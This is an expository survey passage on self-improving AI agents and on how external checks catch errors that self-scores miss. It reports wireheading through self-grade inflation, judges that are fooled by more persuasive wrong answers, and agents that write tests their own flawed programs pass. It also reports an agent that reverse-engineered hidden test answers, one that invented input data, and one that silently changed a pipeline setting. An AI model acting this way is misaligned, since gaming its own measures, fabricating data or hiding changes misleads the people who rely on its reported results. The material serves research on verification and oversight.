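These loops did not change the models' weights. But if training rewards a model for the grade it gives itself, the model can learn to give itself high grades. Researchers call this wireheading, which means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of earning the reward.

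Africa and Ting (2025) tested this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. Each training run had 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

- **Control:** the model does the task, and its reward is an external score.
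- **Honest:** the model also grades itself, but the reward is still the external score.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade is the reward.

In the third condition, if honest work earns a reward of at most *r*, which is less than 1, and the model can always give itself a 1, then inflating the grade increases the reward by at least 1 − *r* each time. The quality of the answer has no direct effect on the reward.

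Llama behaved much as this predicts. In summarisation, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Mistral inflated its grades too, but still reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic.

Grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average external score, was about 0.92 for summarisation and 0.20 for film reviews when the self-grade was the reward. When the reward ignored the self-grade, inflation was still about 0.55 for summarisation but close to zero or negative for the other two tasks. Using the self-grade as the reward therefore added only about 0.37 of the 0.92 for summarisation.

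Even the 0.55 gap may not be overconfidence. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary can use different words and score low, so a self-grade of 0.75 and a ROUGE score of 0.20 could both be reasonable. Comparing the two conditions that include a self-grade largely avoids this problem, because both use the same scale.

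Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks. Inflation also differs between tasks because a self-grade can't exceed 1, which limits inflation to 1 minus the external score. For example, a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate its grade by at most 0.20.

Training a model on its own verdicts can also make its wrong answers more convincing. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 models answer school maths problems, judge their own answers and train on the ones they accepted. In the main experiment, the share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

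To find out whether the judge had become lenient or the answers more persuasive, Zhou used the original judge, from before this training, on answers from before and after it. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89%. Judges from other companies also accepted more wrong answers. Even a rule that required three different judges to agree let 55% of the wrong answers through.

In a comparison run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the judge's pass rate stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by about 3 points. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the models from reasoning before they answered. When the models could reason, the gap after training was only about 9 to 13 points, because the judge had fewer wrong answers to accept.

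### When more rounds help

More rounds can improve the work if the score that decides what to keep is hard to game. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites a research agent's code. Each new version works on a set of tasks using visible scores, but the system keeps that version only if it beats the best earlier one on hidden data.

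In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the average hidden score from 0.703 to 0.778. The 0.778 is probably slightly inflated, since it is the best of many noisy scores. But on four benchmarks not used in the selection, the final agent also matched or beat one that the company's engineers had developed over two years. On a separate set of kernel tasks, reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% (from 21 to 12 of 38 cases), though the researchers don't know which rewrites caused the drop.

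The version accepted at step 47 did better than the final version, from step 85, on two of the four outside benchmarks.

The feedback also has to identify a real fault. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls a failing test a counterexample because it shows a specific case in which the program is wrong. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) compared kinds of outside feedback on work that had stopped changing under self-refinement. Feedback on the wrong problem changed the work almost as much as targeted feedback, but nearly all the useful changes came from targeted feedback.

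An agent can get some of this benefit without running its code, if it has something reliable to check the code against. *RubricRefine* (2026) describes a method that checks each call to a software tool against the tool's documentation. The method worked better than free-form self-critique on every model tested. When wrong code returned an answer without an error, it also worked better than feedback from running the code. But it made results worse when the documentation was wrong.

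Similarly, a judge does better if it works out its own answer before considering the one it is grading. Zhou found that this cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 72% to about 1%. For a maths problem, the judge can compare the two final answers. For a plot, it would need to calculate the plotted values from the data.

More informative visible tests don't always narrow the gap between visible and hidden scores. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. They suggest that such tests help an agent that can do the work but lacks the right feedback, and that they can backfire when the work is too hard.

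Most of the improvement from repeated revision tends to come early. In *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026), a model revised written instructions for using software tools based on how well they worked in practice. The success rate rose from 67.3% to 76.6% after two revisions, then fell to 75.3% after a third. Judging by the published percentages, that drop is only about two tasks out of 150, so the third revision may have done no harm.

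Some of the improvement over several rounds may not come from the feedback. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) points out that later rounds also give a model more attempts and more computation. For a fair comparison, the model can also be run without feedback for the same number of attempts.

An agent can check whether its extra rounds helped by scoring its first and latest versions on cases it never used for selection. Hu and Tang did this with 64 questions, which took about a tenth as much scoring as evaluating every rewrite in a loop that used 16 questions. The estimated gain was correct on average, but a single estimate was typically off by about 6 points, which is as large as many of the gains. Detecting an improvement of a few points would therefore take several hundred questions.

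## How external checks catch what self-scores miss

An external score helps most when it also determines which version the agent keeps. To test this, Guo and colleagues first measured how far self-improving agents misjudge their own programs, then used a small hidden test to decide whether each agent moved on to its next version.

### Ten rounds of self-written tests

Seven models wrote programs to play five Atari games, including Breakout and Pong. Each run began with a weak program and a few tests. In each of ten rounds, the agent read its code and test results, then rewrote both the program and the tests. The tests produced a self-score from 0 to 1. The researchers measured the final program's average score over 30 complete games that the agent never saw.

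All 35 final self-scores were at least 0.70, yet 15 of the 35 programs did worse than random play. Six of the 15 were Pong programs that scored the game's minimum of −21, only slightly below random play's average of −20.7. The other nine are stronger evidence that self-scores can be wrong. In Seaquest, for example, GPT-5.5 gave itself 1.00 for a program that scored 0, while random play scores about 68.

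Some agents never found a working strategy but wrote tests that their programs passed. Others found one and then overwrote it. For example, in one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while still passing nearly all the tests the agent had written.

The hidden games also followed slightly different rules, such as sometimes repeating the program's last action. An agent could therefore write accurate tests for the game available to it and still overrate its program.

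The Atari failure rate of 15 out of 35 should not be expected of scientific programs, because a physics task usually comes with equations that determine the right answer, while the Atari agents had to learn what worked by trial and error. But the finite element agents also wrote tests that shared their programs' mistakes, so the same cause of failure occurs in scientific code. An external check is harder to set up for a data analysis than for a game, because somebody usually has to construct a case with a known answer, while a hidden game produces a reliable score automatically.

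### A limit on the agent's own evidence

Guo and colleagues also derived a limit for any rule that accepts or rejects changes using only what the agent can see:

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

Here α is the chance that the rule rejects a good change, meaning one that doesn't make the program worse, and β is the chance that it accepts a bad one. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the agent's evidence differs between good and bad changes. It is the largest difference in how often any particular observation occurs after each kind of change, and it runs from 0 to 1.

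The rule accepts good changes with probability 1 − α and bad ones with probability β. Acceptance depends only on the evidence, so these two probabilities can differ by at most TV. That gives (1 − α) − β ≤ TV, which rearranges to the bound.

If the total variation distance (TV) between what an agent sees for good changes and for bad ones is 0.2, its rates of rejecting good changes and accepting bad ones add up to at least 0.8, so one of them must be at least 0.4. Suppose the agent's tests pass for 95% of good changes and 75% of bad ones, and nothing else it sees helps tell them apart. If it accepts every change that passes, it will reject 5% of the good changes and accept 75% of the bad ones. A stricter rule can lower the 75% only by raising the 5% by at least as many percentage points.

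The bound doesn't give the size of TV for a real agent. In the BOBA-Bench sample, the agent's last test run passed for 78% of wrong submissions and 73% of correct ones. If a gate used only that result, TV would be 0.05 and the gate's error rates would add up to at least 95%. Agents also see their code and the full test output, so their TV may be much higher. But if good and bad changes look nearly the same to the agent, thinking more carefully about the same evidence won't separate them.

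### A hidden audit with a one-bit answer

The gate that Guo and colleagues built, called SEAL, works like this:

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests. The harness rejects them if they fail basic validity checks.
2. The harness runs the agent's tests and logs the self-score, which has no effect on the decision.
3. It runs the current program and the new one on a hidden audit, a fixed set of games that the agent can neither see nor change. The final evaluation uses different games.
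4. It accepts the new program unless its audit score is clearly lower than the current program's.
5. After a rejection, it restores the earlier program together with that program's tests.
6. It tells the agent only "accept" or "reject".

"Clearly lower" means lower by more than a margin δ = max(δ_min, ρ|*b*|), where *b* is the current program's audit score. With the invented settings δ_min = 1 and ρ = 0.1, a program that scores 20 has a margin of 2. The harness would accept a replacement that scores 18.5 and reject one that scores 17.

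The one-bit answer keeps the agent from optimizing for the audit score. Restoring the old tests matters too, because the agent may have tailored the new ones to the program that failed.

The margin allows for noise, but small losses can add up. If the starting score is 20, programs that score 18, 16.2 and 14.6 could all pass in turn. *Regimes* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a loop that tests each change on held-out questions. Every change can pass while the final system is no better than an earlier version.

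### How much of the gain came from rollback

A gate can help simply by restoring old versions, whatever evidence it uses. To separate this effect from the value of the audit, Guo and colleagues compared three setups with the same number of proposals. The table shows final Breakout scores.

| Model | No protection | Rollback using the agent's own tests | Rollback using the hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|
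| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| **Average** | **7.7** | **13.9** | **15.4** |

Rollback using the agent's own tests produced 6.2 of the 7.7 points gained. The hidden audit added the other 1.5, which could be chance because the experiment covered only four models and one game. All three setups reached similar peaks, but agents without rollback then lost an average of 6.9 points, compared with 0.5 and 0.4 for the two kinds of rollback.

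These tests may have helped so much, even though they were unreliable, because a gate can protect earlier progress without distinguishing good changes from bad ones. If most late changes do harm, even rejecting some of them at random will preserve more of that progress.

A larger comparison on Breakout favours the audit more strongly. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, averaged 30.0 with the audit and 13.4 with rollback using its own tests. But the setups could make different numbers of proposals, and repeated runs varied widely, with Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's three audit runs differing by as much as 52 points. The audit probably helps, but these results don't show how much.

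Stricter rules for the agent's own tests did not reliably help. One rule stopped the agent from weakening its tests, and another required each program to beat a trivial baseline. Under each rule, four of the six models did worse than with neither rule.

In three other games, the audit improved the final score in 9 of 12 comparisons, with two ties and one slightly lower score. Both ties were Pong programs stuck at −21, which the audit couldn't improve because it only protects good programs the agent has already found.

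### Reference solutions and convergence studies

Analysis code has no built-in game score, so an external check has to get its answer from somewhere else. These are the main options:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Wrong formulas, signs or units in the cases it covers | Errors in other cases |
| Convergence study | Results that depend on the mesh or step size | The wrong equation, solved accurately |
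| Planted known answer | Bias, lost data, understated uncertainty | Problems that the simulated data don't contain |
| Held-out data | Work that fits only the visible cases | An error that affects both sets of data |
| Rerun from raw data | Invented inputs, dropped rows, unrecorded steps | Bad measurements, or a misreading that the second analyst shares |
| Plotted values against the source table | Wrong bars, swapped labels, outdated figures | Errors already in the table |

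In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reference solutions to find errors in simulations that ran. They gave models 220 descriptions and asked them to turn each into an input file for MOOSE, a program that simulates physical processes such as heat flow. Experts had written a correct file for each description. A conventional program worked out which equations each model's file encoded and compared them with the equations in the experts' file.

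When three models repaired their files using only error messages, 39% to 40% of the 220 cases ran but didn't match the intended physics closely enough to pass. Feedback about the equations lowered this to between 28% and 31%. But the experts' version of the equations was hidden during repairs, so the harness compared each file with the model's own statement of them. This could catch a term that the model had listed and then left out of the file, but not one it had misunderstood from the start.

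A convergence study tests whether the program solves its equations accurately. It may not, even if the equations match the experts' perfectly. Many numerical methods divide an object into pieces of size *h* and have an error of about *Chᵖ*, where *C* is a constant and *p* depends on the method. Suppose three runs, each with pieces half the size of those in the run before, give 1.16, 1.04 and 1.01. The result changes by 0.12 and then by 0.03, which is a quarter as much, so *p* = 2 and the results are approaching 1.00. If *p* should be 2 in theory but the changes only halve each time, the program probably has a bug.

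A program that uses the wrong stiffness for a steel bar will converge as neatly as a correct one, but to the wrong answer. Hamdi and colleagues therefore describe convergence studies, exact solutions and checks of physical properties as complementary.

Software can run many of these checks automatically. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a problem has a well-defined solution, whether the program converges and how large the error can be. These checks cut silent failures from 42% to 1.5% of 134 cases in 12 scientific fields. However, they require a problem with a precise mathematical form, so they don't apply to something like a chart of sales by shop.

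### Planted answers

Particle physicists often test an analysis by adding a known signal to simulated data and checking whether the analysis recovers it. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) grades agents this way. An agent gets one simulated dataset and up to seven and a half hours to write a pipeline, such as one that measures the mass of the Higgs boson. The harness then freezes the pipeline and runs it on 10 to 40 hidden datasets, depending on the task, with different planted values and detector behaviour.

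An agent that reports the real Higgs mass, 125 GeV, will be wrong on a dataset where the mass is 115 GeV. A pipeline tuned to the visible dataset will do badly on the others, and a guess is unlikely to be right on all of them.

The score also tests whether the stated uncertainty is honest. If a pipeline reports a value *x* with uncertainty σ and the planted value is *t*, its penalty relative to an expert's analysis is

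Δ = ln(σ / σ_ref) + ½(*z*² − 1), where *z* = (*x* − *t*) / σ

and σ_ref is the expert's uncertainty. Suppose an agent's errors are typically as large as σ_ref but it claims half that uncertainty. The first term falls by 0.69, a reward for apparent precision. But a typical *z* is now 2 instead of 1, which adds 1.5. The penalty is about 0.81, which cuts the score to about a fifth of the expert's.

On average over four tasks, Gemini 4 Argon reached 60% of the expert score, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. Agents understated their uncertainty far more often than they overstated it. With one real dataset and no known answer, these overconfident results would have been hard to detect.

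Planted answers test only the problems that the simulation contains. In one calibration task, six Gemini 4 Argon sessions beat the expert analysis, largely by claiming uncertainties about half as large. The expert's uncertainties also allow for differences between simulated and real collisions, which the hidden datasets don't include, so the larger uncertainties might be right for real data.

The same limit applies to the invented battery study, in which a filter removed every battery from one test rig. A tester could create fake data in which batteries wear out faster on that rig. The agent's script would report too small a loss only if the fake data also lacked temperature readings for that rig. If the readings were present, the filter would keep those batteries and the test would miss the problem.

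Testing an analysis on data with no effect can also expose false positives. The system in *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026) generates some datasets with a known effect and others with none. It also plants violations of the method's assumptions to see whether the analysis detects them. But an agent writes the program that generates the data, so the same misunderstanding could still affect both the test and the analysis.

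### Held-out data, reruns and plotted values

A large enough set of held-out cases can show whether an improvement extends beyond the cases an agent worked on. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a self-improving system raised its pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. The paper treats this close match as evidence of real improvement. But the hidden gain was only two cases out of 19, and a gain of one case would have been 5.3 points. The system's other hidden sets had only four to eight cases, which the paper says is too few to reveal much beyond gross failure.

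Wahi points out that fresh inputs can reveal memorised answers, but that the same judge may reward the same empty phrases in every new case. Detecting this bias requires an independent grader.

A rerun should start from the original files, because a script can contain invented data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that had to combine results from published studies. It couldn't read some of the numbers because they were in images of tables, so it made up values in its code using assumed baselines. It reported an effect of −2.55 with a p-value of 0.047. Some other inputs were real, but the main conclusion depended on the invented ones.

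Rerunning that script would give the same result every time. Someone who checked the published studies would find no source for the invented numbers, and an auditor with the code and logs might notice the assumptions. A second analyst starting from the raw battery data would probably notice that half the batteries were missing, unless they applied the same filter out of habit.

Plots need a separate check because a script can calculate the right values and still plot the wrong ones. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that research agents now commonly produce figures, but that checks that the figures match their data are weak or missing.

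A vision-language model could read the values off the finished image and compare them with the table. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately models read such values, using 1,119 questions about figures in biology preprints with released data. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5% of the correct value for 87.5% of questions, and within 2% for 73.8%. Models often gave the nearest labelled tick instead of the true value. For one bar that reached 4.99 on an axis labelled only up to 4, eight of the 16 models answered 4.

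Reading values from a plot's image is accurate enough to detect bars that are twice as tall as they should be, but not a 2% error. Reading the numbers directly works better. When a coding agent received the source tables instead of the figures, its accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.4% and its cost fell by 72%. For a new plot, a harness can extract the bar heights from the plotting program before it draws the image.

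People checking the questions found eight published figures that disagreed with their source data. This count can't be used to estimate how often published figures are wrong, because the pipeline had already discarded candidates whose figure and data differed by a large margin.

The check also has to compare the chart with the original data. In the invented sales example, all ten bars match the agent's merged table, so only a comparison with the original sales file would reveal the duplicated rows.

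### Executable checks combined with judge models

Some qualities, such as whether a report's conclusions are reasonable, are hard to test with a program. Two recent systems use executable checks where they can and a judge model for the rest.

AutoXRD, which Wu and Sun (2027), in *AutoXRD*, describe, analyses powder X-ray diffraction. This technique reveals a material's crystal structure from the pattern of X-rays it scatters. The agent fits a model of the crystal to the measured peaks in small steps. For structured steps, it first predicts how a particular diagnostic will change. Crystallography software computes the new fit, and fixed rules decide whether to keep it:

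- The overall misfit may rise by at most 2%.
- The measure of unexplained peaks may rise by at most 0.02.
- The fit must not add any physical impossibilities.
- When the software reports correlations between parameters, none may exceed 0.98.
- The agent's prediction must come true, and a combined quality score must improve.

The rule about unexplained peaks guards against a mistake that language models easily make. In one test question, a new fit reduced the overall misfit but left a new peak unexplained, and nine of ten models accepted it. On a set of related questions, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 90.0 with the acceptance checks and 72.5 without them. A final scientific review added about as many points on another set of questions. The other four components that Wu and Sun tested added only 1 to 2.5 points each.

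The benchmark also grades complete analyses. A run scores zero if it fails the execution or physical checks. Otherwise, numerical accuracy counts for 55% of the score, a judge model's assessment for 30% and the output files for 15%.

Passing the checks did not guarantee a correct result. In indexing, or working out the size and shape of a crystal's repeating unit, 90% of runs passed but the average accuracy score was only 26.9 out of 100. The checks showed that the agent had run an analysis and got a physically possible answer, but such an answer can still be wrong. The judge's average score was also low, at 33.2, so it did not simply approve every run that passed.

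*An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (Zhang, Smith and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to programs that use PETSc, a library for large numerical calculations. A program scores zero if it doesn't compile, run, pass a memory check and use the library's functions correctly. Otherwise, the framework compares its output with a reference answer, measures its speed, and uses fixed rules and a judge model to assess qualities such as readability and choice of solver.

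Three models from 2025 and early 2026 made 54 attempts without being able to run their code, and 25 failed a gate because the code either crashed or didn't compile. A harness can detect such failures before it calls a judge model.

The reference comparison is not a gate, so a program can fail it and still earn points for speed and style. Correctness accounts for 35% of the total score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's clean but inaccurate solution to one set of equations scored about 49 out of 100. This scoring may be reasonable for a benchmark that compares several skills, but an agent that uses the total to decide when to stop would be safer with accuracy as a gate.

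The researchers also had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 judge the same programs. Their total scores for the 12 programs that passed the gates differed by only 1.1 points on average. Some of this agreement comes from executable checks, which count toward the totals and don't depend on the judge. The two judges may also share biases, and nobody has yet compared their scores with those of PETSc experts.

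### When the external check is wrong or missing

An agent can learn the answers to a hidden test from repeated feedback. In one fluid-flow task in *EdgeBench* (2026), the evaluator reported the error for each hidden case, and an agent worked out the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. In response, the developers made the feedback less detailed and limited how often agents could submit.

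A yes-or-no answer reveals much less, but it still depends on the hidden cases. An agent that uses each answer to write its next version will gradually adapt to those cases. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues that restricting feedback, as sealed audits do, doesn't account for the information the answers still reveal. Its method, REUSE, requires stronger evidence to account for every sequence of answers the agent could have received.

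The standard of proof rises quickly. Suppose that an agent proposes one change per round, and the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run must stay below 5%. For a change in round 10, after two earlier acceptances, REUSE allows an error probability of

0.05 × (1/110) × (1/12) × (1/36) ≈ 0.000001

The factors 1/110 and 1/12 spread the 5% over the possible rounds and numbers of acceptances. The 36 is the number of ways to place two acceptances among nine rounds. To pass, the new version would have to win at least 20 of the cases where the two versions' results differ, even if it lost none.

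Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies forest cover. They used 200 rounds of proposed changes and the same 2,000 hidden cases throughout. Over 30 runs, a rule that always accepted the best-scoring improvement made about 390 replacements, but 75 of them brought no improvement on 50,000 fresh cases. REUSE made about 96 replacements, and all of them were real improvements.

The final programs were about equally good, though, with gains of 7.04 points for the simple rule and 7.02 for REUSE, so the false acceptances did little damage in this experiment. They would matter more to someone who wanted to know which changes helped, since about a fifth of the accepted changes did not help.

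The Atari runs lasted only ten rounds, so their one-bit answers probably leaked little information. When Guo and colleagues revealed the audit scores as well, five of six models did worse on average and the sixth's average did not change, but the runs varied too much to measure the effect precisely.

An audit can also rank two programs in the wrong order. In a longer Breakout run, SEAL replaced a program that scored 12.7 on the audit with one that scored 14.2. In the final evaluation, the old program scored 17.6 and the new one 13.8. The gate then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the agent kept the worse program. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) points out that passing a finite set of tests shows only that the program passes those tests. For data analysis, the hidden cases should therefore include problems found in real files, such as missing readings and duplicate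 names.

The ranking can also change when the environment reacts to the program. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed external verifier's choices with results in simulated games where other players could adapt. In 51 of 90 cases, none of the verifier's top choices was among the best after the players had responded. A data file doesn't react to the script that reads it, so this matters less for ordinary analysis than for an agent that sets prices or controls an experiment.

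Exploratory work is harder to audit because the right answer, or even the right method, may be unknown. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), two coding agents ran a fixed pipeline on simulated data with 100 planted signals, and one changed the minimum signal strength without saying so. The researchers could identify the change because they had specified the correct behaviour in advance. They warn that this kind of check isn't possible when an agent chooses the method.

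Some checks still work without a reference answer. Researchers can test a method on planted signals before applying it to the real data, and two people can analyse the same raw files independently. In HEP-Ex-Bench, many of the poor Higgs-mass analyses also failed a test of how well their models fitted the data, and that test doesn't require the true mass. But no test can show whether batteries without a temperature reading belong in the average. That depends on what the laboratory wants to know, so someone there has to decide.
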